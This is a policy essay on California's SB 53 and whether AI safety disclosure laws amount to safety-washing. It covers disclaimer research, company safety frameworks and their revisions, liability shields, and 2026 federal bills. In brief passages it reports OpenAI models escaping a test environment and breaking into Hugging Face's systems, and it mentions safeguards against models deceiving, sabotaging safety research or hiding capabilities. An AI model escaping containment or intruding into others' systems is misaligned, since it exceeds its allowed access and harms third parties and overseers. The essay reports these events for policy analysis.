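Legislators have long known that people can mistake disclosure for approval. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company must generally file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. Section 23 of the act makes it unlawful to tell a buyer that registration means the SEC has approved the shares or found the statement accurate. SEC rules also require the prospectus, the document investors receive, to carry a notice that the SEC has done neither. Congress later similarly barred cigarette makers from claiming that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved their products.

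SB 53 is a similar disclosure law, but it has no equivalent clause. Its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might cover a company that claimed California had found its model safe. But the law does not require a company to tell readers of its framework that no official has judged the contents. Critics could ask for such a notice without giving up much politically, and few developers would have a good reason to object.

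Experience with dietary supplements suggests that a notice would achieve little. Since 1994, American makers have been able to claim, without FDA evaluation, that a supplement affects the body's structure or function, such as by supporting the immune system. The label must state that the FDA has not evaluated the claim and that the product is not meant to treat or prevent any disease.

Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact* summarizes a *Health Affairs* review of 11 studies of these disclaimers. In the experiments, researchers randomly showed people products with or without the disclaimer and found little difference in how people viewed them. Consumers often didn't notice the disclaimer, and many who did still believed the FDA had evaluated the product. In the largest survey, of 3,500 adults, 48.8% of supplement users and 45% of non-users agreed with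 a false statement about approval.

According to the trade magazine MM+M, the same review found that many consumers dismissed the disclaimer as a formality to protect the maker from liability. It also found that people thought a product was safer when told that the FDA had approved it, although not every experiment has found this. If people respond to approval but ignore disclaimers, a legislature will find it hard to write a rule that informs people without also reassuring them.

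Disclaimers can even backfire. The FDA tested disclaimers meant to tell consumers how strong the evidence was for health claims graded from A to D. For supplements, the verbal disclaimers had no consistent effect. In another format, the disclaimers on A-level and B-level claims raised people's ratings of the science, which the agency had meant to lower. These disclaimers described the strength of evidence, so the result may not apply to a statement that nobody has evaluated a product. But it is consistent with the broader conclusion of *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising* (Green and Armstrong, 2012), which found no evidence that mandatory disclaimers benefit consumers.

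Fuller explanations seem to work better. When researchers taught consumers how the 1994 law works, they rated supplements as less safe and less effective than a control group did. That is encouraging for campaigners who want to explain the limits of SB 53, but teaching millions of people about a statute is much harder than printing a sentence on a label.

The supplement studies also don't show that the 1994 supplement law caused the false belief that the FDA approves supplements. Shoppers know that the FDA approves medicines, and supplements come in similar bottles, so they might believe the same thing without the law. Similarly, people may already assume that the government checks powerful AI models because it checks many other dangerous products. If so, an incremental rule would add little to that mistake.

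### Whether approval raises trust in AI

The best recent experiments are about medicine. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to imagine that an AI system would diagnose a rash from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of medical visits and chose one from each pair. The researchers varied the visits' features at random to estimate the effect of each feature. FDA approval raised the chance that people would choose a visit by 11 percentage points. Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a private medical centre, had the same effect, and certification by a local hospital added 8 points. The AI's performance mattered far more. People were 32 points more likely to choose a system that outperformed specialists than one that did worse than a general practitioner.

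Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, in which 340 American patients compared labels for an app that detects irregular heartbeats. Mentioning regulatory approval made patients 19 points more likely to trust a device, a larger effect than anything else on the label had. The effect was 25 points among patients with high health literacy and 14 among those with low, so we can't attribute it to poor understanding. Approval would involve a real check, so it makes sense to trust an approved device more.

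The labels also described something closer to a safety framework, a plan for the maker to audit the device either proactively or reactively. The type of plan changed trust by less than a tenth of a point, so patients apparently didn't care which one the maker had. The experiment can't show whether a plan is more reassuring than no plan, because every label included one.

These results support the premise for rules under which an authority approves a product. They apply to SB 53 only if people mistake compliance for approval. Evidence on weaker signals, such as labels from private bodies, is mixed. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one experiment in which trust labels raised users' trust in AI and another that found no effect. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment services, describes a possible explanation: a label may raise trust in a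 system people doubt but add nothing once they trust it enough.

Information about regulation can also make people more worried. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, randomly assigned more than a thousand American managers to read about different proposals for regulating AI. Managers who read about regulation attached more importance to ethical problems such as safety and bias, and became less inclined to adopt AI. This is the opposite of what we would expect if regulation made AI look approved, though the managers were reading about rules that might burden their own firms, and the experiment took place before ChatGPT was released.

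An experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) suggests that people assume some protection by default. Members of the public imagined working at a company and believing that its largest AI model had come to have experiences of its own. Among 250 people who heard nothing about safeguards against the model suffering, 34% gave one of the two most negative answers about the project, compared with 60% of the 258 people who were told there were no safeguards. The scenario is very different from catastrophic risk, but if people assume protections exist unless told otherwise, a law that announces such protections may not change opinion much.

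### Whether reassurance weakens support for stricter rules

Trust matters to the charge mainly because it might reduce the demand for restriction. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans and found that those who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. This is only a correlation, and enthusiasm for AI could easily cause both the higher trust and the lower support for restrictions.

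The strongest experimental support comes from research on companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested voters, activists and government officials, and found that modest programmes made all three groups less keen on strict regulation. Malhotra (2019) reports that in simulations based on these experiments, supporters of regulation dominated in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when the whole industry adopted a shallow programme, and 4% when it adopted a demanding one. People cared more about how many companies took part than about how much the companies did. He concludes that industry-wide greenwashing may be effective.

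This should worry supporters of SB 53, because the law extends a voluntary practice to every large developer. But the result has not held up well. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) reports two preregistered experiments with more than 2,800 Americans in total. Learning about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no significant effect on support for bottle-deposit laws. Learning about Walmart's efforts to protect bees from insecticides raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. People thought the problem was already being solved, which was associated with lower support, but they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the rules, which was associated with higher support. Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier test of an industry-wide programme and found no effect in the full sample and a drop of less than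 2 points among people who had taken in the information.

One government measure can also reduce support for another. In experiments on climate policy, people supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose a painless measure to promote green energy. This effect disappeared once they learned how little that measure achieves. If the same is true of AI regulation, supporters of a reporting law could prevent much of the harm by being frank about its limits.

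American opinion shows little sign of complacency so far. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In June, 89% of the 1,690 adults surveyed for Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) supported mandatory disclosure of safety tests, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system. Most people evidently don't see disclosure as a substitute for that power. They are also suspicious of rules that the industry proposes, which 43% thought mainly benefit the companies and only 9% thought mainly protect the public. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar pattern in a seven-country experiment, where people generally preferred public rules to private self-regulation and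 put safety ahead of innovation.

These polls can't show what opinion would have been without SB 53, and many respondents had probably never heard of it. The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act* reports a survey of 1,001 people about a far more prominent law. A law can hardly reassure people who don't know it exists, so the charge is more plausible when it concerns legislators, judges and corporate buyers, who know about these laws and whose decisions matter more. In the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, modest programmes weakened support for strict rules among officials as well as voters.

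No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of a frontier AI disclosure law on any of these audiences, though one would not be difficult to run. Researchers could tell one group of legislative staff that a developer complies with SB 53, tell a second group this and also what the law leaves out, and tell a control group neither. They could then ask everyone whether the developer should need a licence for its next model. Lower support in the group told only about compliance would be the first direct evidence that these laws make the race look approved.

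## Safety-washing and how far the comparison reaches

If legislators, judges and buyers tend to take regulation as approval, a company can benefit by showing them something reassuring. Critics of AI developers call this safety-washing. They object that a law like SB 53 makes every large developer publish the kind of document that companies used to publish for show. The term is adapted from "greenwashing" in environmental debates, and some of its implications do not apply to a statute.

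### From hotel towels to ethics guidelines

Most histories credit the American environmentalist Jay Westerveld with coining "greenwashing" in a 1986 essay. He had noticed hotels asking guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the planet. The request cut the hotels' laundry bills, and he thought they were doing little else to reduce waste. The hotels' claim was true, since reusing towels does some good, but guests might infer much more from it than it justified.

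"Ethics washing" became a common phrase around 2019, during a dispute over the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI. The Commission had convened 52 experts, many of them from industry. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. He wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that after industry members objected, the final text kept only some of these and called them "critical concerns". He thought companies were encouraging ethical debate to delay real regulation, though he still considered the guidelines the best available anywhere.

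Metzinger's worry is close to the charge, but the EU's AI Act, adopted five years later, counts partly against it. The act bans some forms of social scoring, though it doesn't cover autonomous weapons. The soft guidelines may have delayed that ban, but they didn't prevent it.

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti accepted that companies use the language of ethics to fend off regulation. But she argued that critics who then dismiss ethics altogether make a similar mistake, because they also treat it as nothing more than a tool of corporate strategy. Likewise, a safety framework may be useful even if a company published it for its reputation.

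The forum post *Beware safety-washing* applied the idea to AI companies and listed several harms. People may work for or fund a harmful company because they misunderstand what it does. A false sense of progress may lead others to prepare less. A company that gets credit for looking safe also has less reason to become safe. The second harm is nearly the same as the charge's claim that reassurance makes restriction less likely.

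### When a more capable model counts as a safer one

"Safety-washing" now has two meanings. The broader one, which matters more for the charge, covers any display of safety measures that earns a company more trust than the measures deserve. The narrower one comes from machine-learning research and concerns test scores. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether popular safety benchmarks measure safety at all, or whether a company could raise its scores just by building a more capable model.

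They took 26 chat models and collected each one's results on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They put every test on the same scale and then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most. A model's capabilities score is that weighted sum:

cᵢ = w₁Bᵢ₁ + w₂Bᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂Bᵢ₁₂,

where Bᵢⱼ is model i's standardized result on test j and wⱼ is the weight of that test. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. Finally they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means that the order is the same, and −100% means that it is reversed. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer.

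| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising advanced AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33% |
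| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, math scores on the two main American college entrance exams correlate at about 82%. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability. They also criticized Google DeepMind for reporting one part of a bias test as a safety result, although that part mostly tracks capability and the test's designers had included it only for comparison.

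These models are far out of date, and the correlations may have changed. A high correlation also doesn't mean a benchmark is worthless, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in one respect, whatever the reason. The objection is to a company taking credit for safety work when it has only built a bigger model.

This kind of washing is probably a minor problem for SB 53. The act calls for assessments of catastrophic risk, and more capable models did worse on the weapons tests, so a company can't improve those results just by scaling up. But developers choose the tests, and Ren and colleagues think companies present capability gains as safety progress especially when public pressure or regulatory scrutiny is high. A developer might therefore fill its reports with flattering benchmarks that have little to do with catastrophe.

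### A test with three conditions

The broad sense of the word needs limits, or it becomes a label for any safety measure that disappoints a critic. A reasonable test is that safety-washing requires a claim of safety, a measure that does little to support it, and an audience that relies on the claim. The hotel card meets all three conditions if guests choose the hotel because they think it is green. A company that admits its safeguards are poor fails the first condition, and one whose boasts nobody believes fails the third, even if it wants to deceive people.

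Published safety frameworks are the obvious thing to test, since SB 53 requires them. They clearly contain safety claims. In the 2025 version of its framework, Anthropic described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels".

The best-studied part is how well the frameworks support such claims. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, but a company that copied its peers' best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall seems to be a matter of choice. Every company scored below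 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and none promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

A more recent assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), is only slightly more favorable. Seven reviewers graded nine companies. On safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The other four had published no framework. The reviewers complained that thresholds are rarely quantitative and that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's own safety advisory group. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and one reviewer founded Encode, which sponsored SB 53, so the graders aren't neutral. Still, both assessments ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest and found even their frameworks deficient.

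A company's safety practice may be better or worse than its framework document suggests. Stelling and colleagues scored only the text, and they note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a report on a model's tests and limits) although its framework promised to share evaluation results. But frameworks do sometimes change what a company does, so at least some are not purely for display. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that this coding model had reached its "High" threshold for cyberattack capability, but it couldn't rule it out, so it applied the misuse safeguards for that level.

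The evidence that anyone relies on the frameworks is weaker. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the index as bad news about the industry, so at least some journalists are not reassured. The clearest example of reliance may be California's legislature, which built SB 53 around the frameworks companies already had. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which had the same computing threshold as SB 53, he warned that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models (quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*).

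"Safety-washing" is a fair description of some frameworks and an exaggeration for others. The charge is easiest to make against xAI's. Enough of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks has affected real decisions that they can't be dismissed as being just for show, though they support much weaker conclusions about safety than a casual reader might draw.

### How the promises have changed

Developers can rewrite their own frameworks. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. About three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. If we also count the 173 new commitments as changes, that share falls to a little under half, which is less alarming but still doesn't show steady improvement.

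| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Company's account of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, to version 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | Itemized list |
| Google DeepMind, version 2 to 3 | 17 | 7 | 8 | Prose announcement |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | Itemized list |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3 | 56 | 4 | 26 | Prose announcement |
| Meta, to version 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | Itemized list |
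| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | None found |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | None found |

Zhu also checked whether a reader could learn of each change from the company's account of the revision. Where a company published an account, it did not specifically identify 64% of the changes and gave no hint of 30%. Of the weakenings, 70% were not specifically identified, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. For example, Google DeepMind had set one threshold at a model that substantially speeds up AI research, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024 rates. The new version dropped the number and the dates, while the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its capability levels.

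Language models did much of the coding under a scheme Zhu wrote, and no other person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. When other models recoded a sample, the figures moved by a few points but the pattern stayed the same. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. Changelog writers may simply be more interested in what they added.

The most important change, reported by the Future of Life Institute, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to stop unilaterally as a model approaches a danger threshold. Anthropic had promised to pause on its own, but since version 3 of its safety framework, released in February 2026, it promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that this retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Another wrote that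 all the developers allow themselves to apply their frameworks less strictly if rivals don't apply similar practices. A framework with that exception can't do much to slow a race, because the company can relax it when competition is strongest.

Anthropic's change is nonetheless a poor example of safety-washing. Stelling and colleagues note that the company published extensive reasons for it, so readers could learn that the pledge was gone, even if the company did not mention many smaller changes in the same revision. xAI's silent edits fit the accusation better. Between February and August 2025, it replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, without clear justification.

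### What SB 53 changes

The main reply to the comparison is that washing works best when nobody can enforce the promises. In 2023, for example, fifteen AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reports that these included earning public trust and were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues. A company that broke one risked little beyond embarrassment. SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and forbids them from misleading people about their compliance.

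Laws against false advertising already cover some greenwashing, so the duty to keep the promise adds more than the ban on lying does. A hotel that announces a plan to halve its waste and then sincerely changes its mind has usually broken no law, but a developer that ignores its own framework breaks the law unless it revises the framework first.

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, and the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, alleged that the release broke the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for models with High cyber capability, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. OpenAI did apply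 its separate safeguards against misuse by customers, but the Midas Project said that the company had put the model in the High category and released it without the misalignment safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and that the extra safeguards were needed only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company had explained this reading in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It believed the model lacked such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this.

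Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on tests of autonomous work, and argued that the company should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. OpenAI also handled uncertainty somewhat inconsistently. It treated the model as High on cyberattacks because it couldn't rule the capability out, but it proceeded as if the model lacked the autonomy capability, which it also couldn't measure definitively. OpenAI could fairly answer that the model had passed all of its cyber thresholds, while its autonomy tests suggested that the capability was absent.

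The state has said little publicly about the complaint. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It does not seem to have announced any finding about GPT-5.3-Codex since.

California has acted on a later and more serious event. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and he sued on 15 November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models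 without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

The lawsuit shows that publishing a framework has not shielded OpenAI from the state. It is weaker evidence that SB 53 itself works, because a state can also use older consumer-protection law to sue a company for misleading the public. A ruling that OpenAI had broken its framework would be much stronger evidence.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

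The comparison holds best for how a framework is created. The developer writes the standard, decides whether a model has met it, and can relax it later. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began similarly, and Edelman's concept of symbolic compliance describes how courts can come to accept such structures as sufficient. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53's requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. His group nonetheless accused one of the largest AI companies of breaking the law, an accusation it could not have based on an advertisement.

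The law's duties on revision are weaker than they look, because a developer must explain why it changed its framework but doesn't have to list what it changed. Zhu found no drop in unannounced changes after SB 53 took effect, although there were only eight revisions to compare. By Zhu's count, xAI's June 2026 revision made 44 material changes, and Zhu could find no published account of them. If the duty to explain applied to that revision, the lack of one looks like a matter for the attorney general. Zhu proposes requiring a list of every material change and its direction, which a marked-up copy would largely provide. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, though it didn't for version 3.

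Legislatures can also appear to offer more protection than they do. SB 53's supporters promoted its protection for whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The state would have misled an employee who trusted the publicity but was not covered, whatever the company had said.

The comparison fails once someone can enforce the text. An advertiser can end a campaign when it becomes awkward, but a large developer must always have a framework in force and follow it. This obligation gives outsiders a reason to read the framework closely and employees an argument for following it, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to make it vaguer. If a court held OpenAI to the stricter reading of its framework, other developers would probably look for places in their own where they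 could safely change "will" to "may". SB 53 would allow those changes, unlike a law that set minimum commitments.

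## Laws that turn compliance into legal protection

A developer that follows its own framework may earn a good reputation, but that helps only if it influences someone. A legislature can protect the developer more reliably by passing a law that says companies that comply can't be sued or can't be stopped. Judges must then protect the company even if they think it is reckless. This version of the charge is easier to test than the others because the evidence is in the text of the law rather than in people's beliefs.

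### What compliance is worth in an ordinary lawsuit

American courts normally treat compliance with a safety rule only as evidence of care. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that judges often follow, a company that obeyed the relevant statute can still be negligent if it should have taken further precautions. Suppose an extortionist uses a developer's model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient's family sues. The developer can tell the jury that it published a framework and ran the tests it described. The jury may give this some weight and still find that a reasonable company would have watched its customers more closely.

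Breaking a rule affects a liability case more than complying with it does. Californian courts presume that a defendant was negligent if it violated a statute and so caused the kind of harm the legislature meant to prevent, to someone the legislature meant to protect. They don't presume that a defendant that complied was careful. Similarly, under the EU's new product liability rules, which cover software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, courts presume that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements, but they don't presume that a compliant product is free of defects.

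Doing what the rest of the industry does isn't a full defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tug owner lost coal barges in a storm that its crews could have avoided with working radios to hear the forecast. Most tugs had no working radios, and no law required them. The appeals court held the owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A developer whose framework closely resembles its rivals' could lose a case in the same way.

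Legislatures sometimes override the normal rule that complying with regulations does not shield a company from lawsuits. In 1995 Michigan barred most lawsuits over FDA-approved drugs, a law it repealed in 2023. The FDA had examined clinical trials of those drugs, so a statute that gave AI developers the same protection just for publishing a safety plan would be far more generous.

### Safe harbours and presumptions of conformity

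A safe harbour protects a company from liability or further duties if it follows stated rules. It is often an affirmative defence, meaning that a defendant who proves one extra fact wins even if everything the plaintiff alleges is true. SB 813, as the Californian senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in 2025, would have given such a defence to developers whose models were certified at the time of an injury. The state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify the models. In the hospital case, the jury might never have considered whether the developer should have watched its customers.

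The bargain gives developers a reason to accept outside checks that no law requires, and a demanding certifier might prevent more harm than occasional lawsuits do. But a developer could choose its certifier, and a lenient one would provide the same defence as a strict one. The bargain's value would therefore depend on how closely the attorney general supervised certifiers.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, fits the charge more closely because it makes the protection conditional on disclosure. It would shield a developer from lawsuits over mistakes that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make while using its product, as long as the developer publishes a model card and the specification that guides the model's behaviour. The shield would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct, but the bill doesn't require anyone to judge whether the published documents describe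 a safe model.

A presumption of conformity is a little weaker. If a company has followed a more detailed document, such as a technical standard, regulators and courts must assume it meets the law's requirements until someone shows otherwise. EU product law grants this presumption to companies that follow harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

Signing the EU's Code of Practice gives a company weaker legal protection than following a harmonised standard would. Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act let providers rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a standard appears, but only companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply. According to the Code's statement of its objectives, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Signing still makes enforcement easier for a company, because the Commission has said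 that it will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the Code, while a company that hasn't signed must show that its own methods are adequate. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, which may reduce it. But the Commission can still find a signatory in breach, and signing gives no immunity from private lawsuits.

### Preemption and the burden of proof

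Preemption protects a developer from stricter state laws, and the value of that protection depends on what Congress requires instead. If a federal act requires a yearly report and forbids states to require more, a company can comply by filing the report, even in a state that would have required an audit. Congress can also preempt lawsuits, as it did for some claims against cigarette makers.

A medical device maker's protection from lawsuits can depend on how thoroughly the FDA reviewed the device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared only because it was substantially equivalent to an older device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court applied the same preemption clause but blocked a suit over a catheter that had passed the FDA's full approval process. By that logic, an AI developer that had only filed a framework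 could still be sued, like the pacemaker's maker, unless Congress wrote a broader clause.

The remaining device limits what the government itself can do. A statute can give officials the power to block a model and then require them to prove so much that they rarely succeed. Imagine a model with a 10% chance of causing $20 billion of damage if its developer releases it today, and a flaw that the developer could fix in a month at a cost of $500 million. The expected damage is

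0.1 × $20 billion = $2 billion,

which is four times the cost of waiting. A judge who weighs expected harms would order the delay. A judge who must find that the harm will probably happen would refuse, because 10% is well short of a half. In practice nobody will know whether the chance is 10% or 1%, so it matters a great deal which side has to carry the doubt.

### Three federal texts from 2026

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI analysed the draft of the Great American AI Act that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. He thought its safety provisions were the best yet proposed at federal level, but that the draft would do more harm than good as written because of its preemption clause.

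The draft would have put a government testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in charge of licensing auditors. Bullock liked this because companies pay their auditors, and without outside rules auditors will compete to cause their customers the least trouble. CAISI could penalize a company for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records. But Bullock was less happy that a company that met both requirements might still be free to ignore the auditor's advice.

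For three years, the draft would also have displaced any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Some commentators thought this meant only the frontier acts in California, New York and Illinois. Bullock expected courts to read it more broadly, by asking what a law does in practice. He cited *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, a matter Congress had reserved to federal law. On that reading, the draft would almost certainly have displaced a Texas ban on developing AI in order to produce child sexual abuse material. Because the draft had no child-safety provisions, developers would have gained this protection without taking on any child-safety obligation in return.

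The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the text and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act, or H.R. 9925. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed the bill because of its narrower preemption, according to a release carried by Capitol Releases. The new preemption clause covers disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets.

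But the auditing category in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also covers any requirement that a developer obtain certification, registration "or other approval" before training or releasing a model, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. That would probably stop a state from licensing frontier models. Unlike the June clause, this one has no end date. A supporter of the charge should object to it more than to anything else in the July bill.

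In other respects, the July bill is too strong to count as an incremental rule. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would license evaluators. Each developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain one. The evaluator would judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, and would report to the government at least every six months. An evaluator would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification and also backed SB 813, welcomed the bill because rival evaluators could improve their methods and would answer for their failures.

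The July bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce block a model without first going to court:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must then decide within 30 days and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
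3. If the Secretary makes a full written finding, a final order can follow. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on fresh findings.
4. The company can challenge the final order in federal court in Washington. The court may overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, so a judge who would have decided differently must often leave it alone.

An order could cover training and internal use as well as release. Ignoring one would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for ten years.

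The U.S. House of Representatives included no compliance defence for developers in the bill, but gave evaluators a very strong one. After a catastrophe, a victim could sue a licensed evaluator only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of it. An evaluator that had followed the rules would be immune as a matter of law. This would remove one reason for evaluators to be careful and leave the threat to their licences as the main one.

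The bill would also benefit developers by making its order procedure the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This provision responds to the Trump administration's use of export controls on 12 June to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock described the legal basis as potentially questionable and noted that the company had no due process. Under the bill, an administration that wanted to do the same would have to follow the procedure or find a different ground.

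Politico published Anthropic's own draft on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes its terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the developers they assessed, provided the amount didn't depend on the result. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The department would have to go to court to block a model, as Hashim complained, and no other agency or official could suspend one.

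| | Great American AI Act draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves evaluators | CAISI licenses them | An under secretary of commerce licenses them | They certify themselves and register with the Commerce Department |
| Who picks the evaluator | The developer | The developer, from those with a licence | The developer |
| Who can block a model | No clear power, even over a company that ignores its auditor | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review afterwards | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
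| State law it would displace | Laws specifically regulating AI development, for three years | Rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting | Rules on the same three subjects, and suspensions of a model on catastrophic-risk grounds |
| Source | Bullock | U.S. House of Representatives | Stanciuc; Hashim |

None of these texts is close to becoming law. The June draft survives mainly through its successor. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the July bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced and had seen no further action by September. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Subramanyam wanted the committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing models. Trahan has since written a revised version. Obernolte has not formally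 joined it, but the two are still talking, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January will lapse.

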